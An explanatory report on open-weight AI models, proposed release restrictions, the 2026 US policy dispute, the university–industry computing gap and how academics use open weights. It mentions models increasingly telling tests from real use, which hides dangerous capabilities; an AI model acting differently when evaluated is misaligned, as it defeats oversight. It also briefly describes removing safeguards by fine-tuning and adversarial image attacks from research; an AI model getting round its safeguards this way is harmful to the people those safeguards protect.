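# Academic researchers' dependence on open AI models and their stake in release policy

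## What are open-weight models, and what limits on their release are proposed?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. The weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The weights are stored in a file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but a model with a trillion weights needs a server full of specialised chips.

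University researchers rarely have the computing power to train large models themselves, so they depend on open-weight models released by companies for much of their work. Many of these researchers also advise governments on whether to limit such releases. That advice has mattered more since July 2026, when a dispute broke out in Washington over open-weight models from China.

The alternative to an open-weight model is a closed one, which outsiders can use only through the developer's website or programming interface (API). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts closed models at one end of a spectrum and open-source models at the other. The developer of an open-source model discloses the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data; a full definition also requires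 a licence to use, study, modify and share the model. Most well-known downloadable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, fall in between because their weights are public but their training data is not. Scientists can therefore study how these models behave but cannot check what data they were trained on. Journalists and officials often call them "open source" anyway.

### What a holder of the weights can do

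Someone using a closed model sends in text and gets text back. The company can log the exchange, filter it, cut the user off, or change the model at any time. The company can do none of this to someone who holds the weights. That person can read the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, alter some of the weights to see what changes, and keep an exact copy so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it knows or does. Some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they see the data and can refuse the job.

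Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but this training only adjusts the weights, so more training can undo it. Closed models are also protected by separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without such programs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

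### The case on each side

Defenders of open weights cite the same abilities as benefits. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the core benefits of open models to anyone being able to access, inspect and alter the weights, which lowers the barrier to entry. A hospital can adapt a model without sending patient records to a supplier, and an outside researcher can look for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose. Another argument concerns ownership. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, whereas a company lets people use a closed model for a time and on its own terms.

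The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back or monitor how people use them, and anybody can remove the safeguards. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international review of the evidence, and drew on over 100 experts and on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats open-weight models as a separate topic within risk management but makes no policy recommendations. It reports that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards do little good if users can remove them. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often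 distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. A company that discovers such a capability after release can still restrict a closed model, but if the weights are public, it can only warn people.

Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting is riskier with open-weight models because their release can't be undone.

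Much of the argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a search engine or an older open model, the new release adds little risk, and a number of academics have therefore argued that regulators should consider the added risk rather than the total. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which should include a closed model only if attackers can actually use it. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A withheld model does almost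 nothing to lower the marginal risk of an open model that matches it. Each open release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can add a great deal of risk in total even if each adds little.

### Kinds of restriction under discussion

"Restricting open weights" can mean quite different things, and a scientist would feel some of them much more than others.

Some proposals would require a government to review any model above a threshold before its developer may publish the weights. The threshold can be the amount of computing used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words and word-parts) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act of 2024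 presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Compute is easy to count, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, partly because of distillation. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in this way yields a far better model than the same amount of computing otherwise would. The threshold can instead be a capability, such as writing working exploits, but the rule then depends on how well tests measure that capability.

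Staged release spreads publication out over time or over groups of users. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November, and watching for misuse in between. A developer can also give vetted researchers access first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered version of staged release, in which each model's openness depends on a risk assessment rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. China seems to be moving towards tiers as well. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an approach in which companies would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier capabilities (those of the most capable models) to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country.

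"Licence" can mean two things here. A developer's licence sets terms for people who download a model. Some are very permissive, while others require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, but these terms restrain only people who comply with them. A government licence would be a permit to publish the weights at all. In the United States, requiring one raises a constitutional problem because weights might count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing regime regardless.

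Liability rules would let developers publish models but make them pay for some of the resulting harm. A cautious company would then withhold any model its lawyers or insurers objected to, even without an official list of banned models. Responsibility would be hard to prove, because thousands of people may alter a model after its release, and a court would have to decide how much the original model contributed to an attack.

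Export controls normally stop goods or technology from reaching particular countries. They fit open weights badly, because a file on a public website is available everywhere, so controlling its export in effect means forbidding its publication. The US Commerce Department recognised this in a January 2025 rule on model weights, which it has since dropped. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the rule exempted published weights, and that the department explained that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". In 2026 the department imposed export controls on a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Lawfare, a law and security publication, calls these the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The department later reversed the decision. The day after it imposed the controls, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (Zhipu's international name)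 released its open GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Training a model takes longer than a day, so at most the timing and marketing were a response to the controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, before weights are public.

Finally, a government can act against models from a particular country by forbidding its own agencies to buy them, requiring companies to disclose that they use them, or prohibiting their use outright. Keeping Chinese models out of American products, for example, directly addresses the worries that American firms will come to depend on Chinese suppliers or that a model has hidden flaws. It does very little to stop criminals, who can download the files from somewhere else. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight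 Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

### The American dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the current debate over limiting open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes K3 as an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July Axios reported that Trump administration officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that report, lists procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings among the options. It adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. According to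 the summary, a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology. That looks doubtful, at least for open weights, because Zhipu is already on the list and its weights are still free to download. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) notes that a White House official said Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5.

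The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia published together with Microsoft, IBM, Meta and others. Google and OpenAI held off at first but signed over the weekend. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports 77 signatories a few days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270. In the letter, which also appears as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", namely that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a broad community of researchers will find and fix weaknesses that a closed company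 would miss. They ask the government to provide more computing for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter names universities among the beneficiaries, but none is on the list of signatories. Those listed are companies, many of which make money from open models, and a few non-profit groups such as EleutherAI.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its closed-model business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this was the aim. He argued that a ban would not address the real danger because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US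 businesses". He called instead for tighter control of chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Nobody in this exchange publicly defended a ban, and the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. They differ on whether openness favours defence. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attack. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years. The signatories' analogy with open-source software is weak here because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. The analogy is much stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can ship a fix within days.

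Of the proposed limits, mandatory testing would affect science most, and the letter doesn't address it. Even a test that applies the same rules to open and closed models could restrict open ones more. If a closed model has a worrying result, its developer can still sell it behind filters. An open model has no equivalent fallback unless someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning (Amodei points to early research on this). Amodei also notes that recent industry proposals for testing would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. That exemption would cover the models academics build, but not the much larger ones that companies publish and academics download.

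### Where policy stood in late November 2026

The first federal measure after the letter exempted open-weight models. In June President Trump had signed an order under which the government may get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House showed companies how this review would work, and that open models would not be covered. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. According to people who knew of the plan, cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would be tested, and only voluntarily, though open models might be included later if their abilities jumped. This is nearly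 the opposite of what the irreversibility argument recommends, since officials would test the models that a company can still withdraw but not those it can't.

Congress has mostly tried to promote American alternatives. In September it advanced a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and domestic competition instead of a general ban.

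In November, the US government still placed no limit on publishing model weights. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad, but the rule concerns hardware (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Two days later, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and the government had not yet taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

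In joint findings published on 20 November, the House committees warned that Chinese models were spreading through the economy much as Huawei's network equipment once did, and that an attacker had used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks that autumn. Their remedies lean towards competition and disclosure. The two chairmen urged the president to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported.

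The stricter limits may come from China. By late July, its Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as a ban on public release. China has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, sees as a possible turn away from the country's long-standing support for open weights. Researchers in Europe or America who work with Chinese models could lose access to new ones even if no Western government restricts them.

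Academics take part in these decisions. The House committees held closed-door roundtables with academic researchers. A professor at the Université de Montréal chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and its writers include people from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Oxford. Governments consult academics because they know how the models work. Many learned this by working with open weights, which they would lose under some of the rules they advise on. CSET observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to emphasize the benefits or risks in the area they care about most, which for a scientist may well be research. Needing the models may affect how academics judge the risks of releasing them, and if it does, governments must decide how much weight to give their advice.

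## How large is the computing gap between universities and companies?

Universities can rarely afford pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pre-training runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and researchers measure it in GPU-days (one GPU working for one day). An academic can typically use a handful of GPUs, while a leading company has the equivalent of a million or more. Most of the research academics do involves no pre-training, so it is less clear how much this gap harms their work.

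### What academics have

The usual figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024, the Brown University team asked academic AI researchers what computing they could use for a single project. Most had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and four was typical. The better equipped could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Renting costs far more than owning. A machine with eight good GPUs sold for under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Two-thirds (66%) rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. Another 41% said that their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which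 limits the size of the model they can train no matter how many GPUs the university owns.

The survey is small and more than two years old. It covers 50 people at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students, and the team recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Researchers who were annoyed about their access to computing may have been more likely to answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on a larger scale, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on it.

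But more recent evidence of a different kind supports the main number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and the median accepted paper used four. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tracked papers at three language-technology conferences through 2025. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more.

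Both datasets include papers from companies and depend heavily on what authors choose to disclose. Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers against their authors' own accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers stated, often for experiments they left out. The true figures are therefore probably somewhat higher, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

### What four GPUs can train

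Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how long training well-known models would take on such hardware. Their main example is Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Training the one-billion-weight version originally took three days on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each at the time), it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings the team could find.

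Most of the difficulty is memory. During training, the GPUs must hold the model's weights, the latest correction to each weight, a running record of earlier corrections, and the intermediate results of the calculation. One technique divides the weights and their corrections among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy. Another discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Both can slow the calculation, but they free memory so that each GPU can process more text at once, which often makes training faster overall. The team tested up to 22 combinations of such techniques for each model and set of GPUs, along with faster code for the model's layers.

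The results are extrapolations. The team timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied by the number of steps in a full run. Nobody trained a model for 18 days, and a real run would lose time to crashes and queues.

| Hardware | Pythia, 1 billion weights | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four RTX 3090s (about $1,300 each) | 77 days | 1,769 days |
| Four A100s | 18 days | 170 days |
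| Four H100s (the generation after the A100) | 8 days | 69 days |
| Eight H100s | 4 days | 32 days |

The better-equipped academics in the survey could get four A100s for eighteen days. The larger model would need them for about 170 days, far longer than the days or weeks that respondents could get. On four RTX 3090s, which are desktop gaming cards, it would take almost five years. Only 10% of respondents had any access to H100s.

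An experiment also usually takes more than one training run. To find out whether a change in the training data helps, a researcher has to train at least two models that differ only in the data. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what happens when few people can afford this. In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, an influential model that links images to text, and researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. More careful comparisons showed years later that the objective deserved less credit, but by then much of the field had built on the first explanation.

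### What a company can train

The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take at least 18.7 million A100-days, about 27,000 times the 680 that the larger Pythia needs. An academic with four A100s would need almost 13,000 years.

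The leading companies now disclose so little that any figure for the computing used to train a 2026 model has to be an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. If that trend has held, a run one year after Grok 4's would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the four A100s would need about 64,000 years to complete it.

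Comparing whole institutions is fairer than comparing one researcher with a company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half went to research and training and the rest to serving users. Texas A&M University was investing $45 million in a machine with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) expected it to be one of the most powerful AI computers at any North American university. The computing power OpenAI used for research and training alone was roughly 1,100 times that of the Texas A&M machine.

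These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how long each institution would need for the same job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, the Texas machine would need more than ten years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and the largest known data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, would need two days. Chips never sustain their rated speed, so both times are underestimates, but the ratio between them is about right.

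The gap is in staff as well as chips. Large training runs need engineers who can coordinate thousands of processors and deal with the ones that fail, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Companies employ these engineers full time, while universities often rely on a PhD student who will leave in a few years.

### How the gap has grown

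Shu and colleagues compared computing capacity at more than 50 US research institutions with that of national laboratories and companies. They estimate that between 2020 and 2025 capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At these rates, capacity multiplies over five years by about 2.3 at universities, 6 at national laboratories and 18 in industry.

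The ranking is believable, but the numbers are rough, and the survey gives little explanation of how they were produced. It also mixes number formats. The national figures count the 64-bit arithmetic that physicists need for simulations, while some of the industrial figures count 8-bit arithmetic, which is good enough for much AI work and runs many times faster on the same chip. The 43% figure also conflicts with the survey's statement that the national laboratories doubled their top speed roughly every 18 months, which would be 59% a year. For the leading AI companies, 78% is probably much too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew about 17-fold in two years.

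Universities have almost disappeared from the lists of important new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 (91.6% of the total), one from a university and five from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so the list doesn't cover every new model. It also excludes academic work that isn't a model, such as a new training method, even if companies widely adopt it.

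Besiroglu and colleagues trace the change further back, using 650 notable models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced about 65% of the models that ranked in the top quarter for computing when they were released. By the early 2020s, that share had fallen to about 10%, and by 2022 teams made up only of industry researchers produced about 81%. That year, developers released 23 models with more than a billion weights, and academic institutions working alone produced one of them.

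### What academics study instead

Academic research topics shifted as the gap grew. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Across all subfields, a 10% rise in these terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

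This is a correlation, and academics' share could have fallen without academics leaving. Companies may have started to publish more in the fields they found profitable, and they also write about large-scale computing more often. Academics also have other reasons to leave a crowded field, where a small improvement is worth more to a company than to a scientist. It is still plausible that academics can't afford the work, because that would also explain why many of them went on to study models that companies had already trained.

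An early example is BERT, a language model whose weights Google released in 2018. The number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. Researchers wrote so many papers about how BERT worked that the subject became known as "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues expected this kind of work to become more common because most academic laboratories could not train such a model from scratch. Their data end in 2022, just before ChatGPT made large language models the centre of the field.

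### Differences among universities and countries

Academic researchers' access to computing varies widely. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, a professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A respondent from Oman wrote that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. A respondent from Switzerland expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. If used for nothing else, those chips could in theory repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten months, but they would still amount to little more than 1% of what OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025.

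The gap may also be narrower in China. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models trained outside industry. They attribute this to government-sponsored laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which get unusually generous funding and computing. But this finding covers the period before 2023, and China's best-known open-weight models now come from companies.

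Allen and Taufer compared computing research at 146 US universities with very high research activity. Median spending was $6.1 million a year in states that qualify for a federal programme to strengthen weaker research systems, and $14.9 million elsewhere. Shared national computers help, but universities in this top research category accounted for 71% of the users between 2014 and 2023 and about three quarters of the computing time. Spending is also becoming more concentrated. In the latest year of a survey of PhD-granting departments, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th.

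Access to computing differs even within one university. Shu and colleagues report that about 70% of the leading American research campuses let departments or professors buy machines for the shared cluster in return for priority. A professor with a large grant can therefore start a job at once while a colleague waits for idle time.

### Is computing what holds academics back?

To find out whether a gap in resources stops people from doing worthwhile research, CSET surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022, about two thirds of them academics (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). Of the respondents, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire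 people, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of computing.

Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most demanding project. This is probably compatible with a computing gap, because an hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on the newest data-centre chip, and the academics had spent significantly less money. The industry sample also consisted of 120 people at all sorts of companies, including small ones, so its average is very weak evidence about the few teams in the world that train frontier models.

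The finding that computing isn't the main constraint is harder to dismiss, because many problems in AI need a good idea or an unusual dataset more than they need a thousand GPUs. But people adapt their plans to the computing they have. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this will truthfully report that computing rarely stops a project, even if it determined which project they chose. Other answers do point to a shortage. Of the respondents, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient computing, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. The academics who already used the most computing worried most about getting enough in future.

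Gelles and colleagues concluded that the computing demands of foundation models affect "a small minority of AI researchers". That was a fair description in 2022, when Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models made up 2% of accepted papers at the eight conferences they studied. The share rose to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024.

Hao and colleagues asked instead whether researchers with more computing publish more successfully. Papers that used more raw processing power tended to get more citations, but the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, and some highly cited papers came from institutions with little computing. The researchers interpret their findings inconsistently, writing in the discussion that more GPUs don't inherently lead to greater impact and in the conclusion that access to GPUs makes publication at a top conference more likely. The evidence for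 the second claim is weak. Only one of the eight conferences makes its rejected papers public, and although these had used somewhat less computing on average, the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

In the largest study of this question, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers and were able to extract full details of the reported GPUs from 5,360. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of all reported computing power, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Beyond those factors, computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. With a different way of ranking citations,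 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

That is good evidence that an academic with four GPUs can write an influential paper, but it isn't evidence against the gap itself. Chen and colleagues found more powerful hardware in papers with industry authors. They measured only the hardware, not how long anyone used it. Their sample also leaves out the extremes on both sides. Companies rarely submit their frontier training runs to language-technology conferences, so the comparison is mostly between small and medium-sized experiments. Published papers also don't show which experiments nobody attempted because they were too expensive.

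A paper can also depend on a great deal of computing power that its authors don't own. Chen and colleagues note that a study done entirely through a company's API may report no GPUs, although the model behind it took an enormous amount of computing to train. Studies that use downloaded models also rely on training done elsewhere. Researchers can do a lot with four GPUs when another organisation has already pre-trained the model, and most academics work this way. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70% to 80% of respondents used their GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones, while 17% reported pre-training models with fewer than a billion weights. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 13% dealt mainly with pre-training, and only those used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

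## What do academics use open models and published methods for?

Most academics start from a model that a company has pre-trained, so what they can study depends on what they can do with that model. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied these uses for CSET in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024), and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. They kept the papers whose methods needed the weights, which left 258, or 242 without duplicates. They sorted the uses into seven groups, and many papers involved more than one.

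| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a small set of data, usually for one task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Read the weights and intermediate numbers to see how the model works | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it needs less memory or computing | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in some other way, for example so that it can handle longer texts | 16% |
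| Continued pre-training | Broaden its general knowledge with a much larger set of data | 8% |
| Combination | Join several models, or parts of them | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | 1% |

### What researchers do with the weights

Researchers fine-tune a model mostly to teach it something its developer neglected. Language models did badly at chemistry, for example, so a team at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading closed models of the time, on many chemistry tasks.

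Researchers can do some fine-tuning on a closed model. In June 2025, OpenAI let customers upload up to 512 megabytes of data, choose one of three training methods and adjust a few settings. But they couldn't see what changed inside the model or try their own training method, so the service was of little use for research on training. A team from the University of Virginia and Princeton, for example, devised a simpler way of scoring a model's answers during fine-tuning and showed on two open models that it worked better than existing methods. Miller and colleagues judged that most of the fine-tuning in their sample would have been impossible through OpenAI's API. In some cases they couldn't tell, because the paper omitted the amount of data used.

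Examining a model depends on the weights even more directly. In one study, researchers found that small edits to a single layer of a model could lead to unsafe answers about biotechnology or finance. Another team attacked models that accept images, using images built to make the model write what the attacker wants, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Anyone who has the weights can build such an image by calculating how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the model's output, while someone with only an API would have to search for one by trial and error.

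Compression matters most to people with little hardware. One common method stores each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes shrinks a seven-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits easily on a gaming graphics card. Researchers study how much worse this makes the model. One team found that Llama 3's performance fell sharply under extreme compression. Researchers at Nvidia instead removed parts of a Mistral model, reducing it from 12 billion weights to eight billion, and reported that it beat other models of that size on common tests. They published the smaller model's weights for others to build on.

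The rarer uses vary. Researchers at Cairo University connected a model that reads chest X-rays to a language model that drafts the radiologist's report. Other teams continued pre-training GPT-2 on Spanish text, or tested whether compressed models ran fast enough on Xiaomi phones. Continued pre-training is probably rare because it takes more data and computing power than most academics have.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues read papers on two closed families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. In all 129 papers that used them, the researchers only sent prompts and studied the replies. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the API. API access was sometimes enough, even for safety research. One team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples and found that it became much less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The team only wanted to know whether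 the model would still refuse, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

The percentages in the table cover only papers that needed weights, because Miller and colleagues dropped all the others. They therefore can't show how much of AI research needs weights. Of the 557 papers they reviewed, 258 needed weights, but that share isn't a rate of dependence either, because many of the other papers mentioned a model without using it.

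Researchers at educational institutions wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers, but Miller and colleagues think this is mainly because academics publish more than anyone else. Half of the papers had authors from companies, and about 35% were collaborations between companies and universities. The sample would not include the same kind of work that a company does on its own closed models.

### How common is the use of open models?

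Two studies have measured how often scientists use open models, and their main figures look far apart. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put the open share at 78%, while *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) put it at 44%.

Since 2019, 78% of the foundation models that scientists used or customised have been open-weight, according to Trišović and colleagues at MIT. The team started with 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and the 522,248 papers, across all fields of science, that cite them. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the paper only mentioned the foundation model, used it unchanged, or customised it by fine-tuning or a similar method.

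But most of these models have little in common with ChatGPT. Vision models, which sort images or outline the objects in them, accounted for 62% of all use. Even in 2024, nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion weights, and in most fields the typical model was at least three years old. A rule aimed at frontier models would not apply to models like these. Between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, against 24% for open models, although closed use started from a very low level.

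Dunivin, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, counted only large language models. A program searched 21 million full-text papers for model names, and a classifier then decided whether the authors had used each model or only mentioned it. In tests, the classifier was right 89% of the time. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%. The share of OpenAI's GPT family had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

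Much of the difference from the MIT figure comes from looking only at papers that used a single model family. Dunivin singled these out because choosing one family reveals a preference, whereas researchers who compare many models tend to include open ones as a matter of course. Among the 2026 papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open one. Across both groups, about 72% of papers used at least one open-weight family. That is close to the MIT figure of 78%, which is a share of adopted models rather than of papers.

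The studies also cover different years and have different limitations. Trišović and colleagues can count a model only if researchers cite it, and closed products often have no paper to cite, so they probably undercount closed models. Their data end in 2024, before most of Qwen's rise. Dunivin reports that the open share of single-family papers has risen steadily since 2023, but he classifies whole families as open or closed, and some Qwen models are closed.

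Neither study shows how many scientists needed open weights. A researcher who uses Qwen to label newspaper articles could usually have used GPT instead. The share of papers that altered a model comes closer to measuring need. Trišović and colleagues estimate that in 2023 about 60,500 papers used a foundation model as it was and 20,700 customised one, so roughly a quarter changed the model. That share leaves out papers that examined a model's internals without changing them, and it includes some that fine-tuned a closed model through an API. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%.

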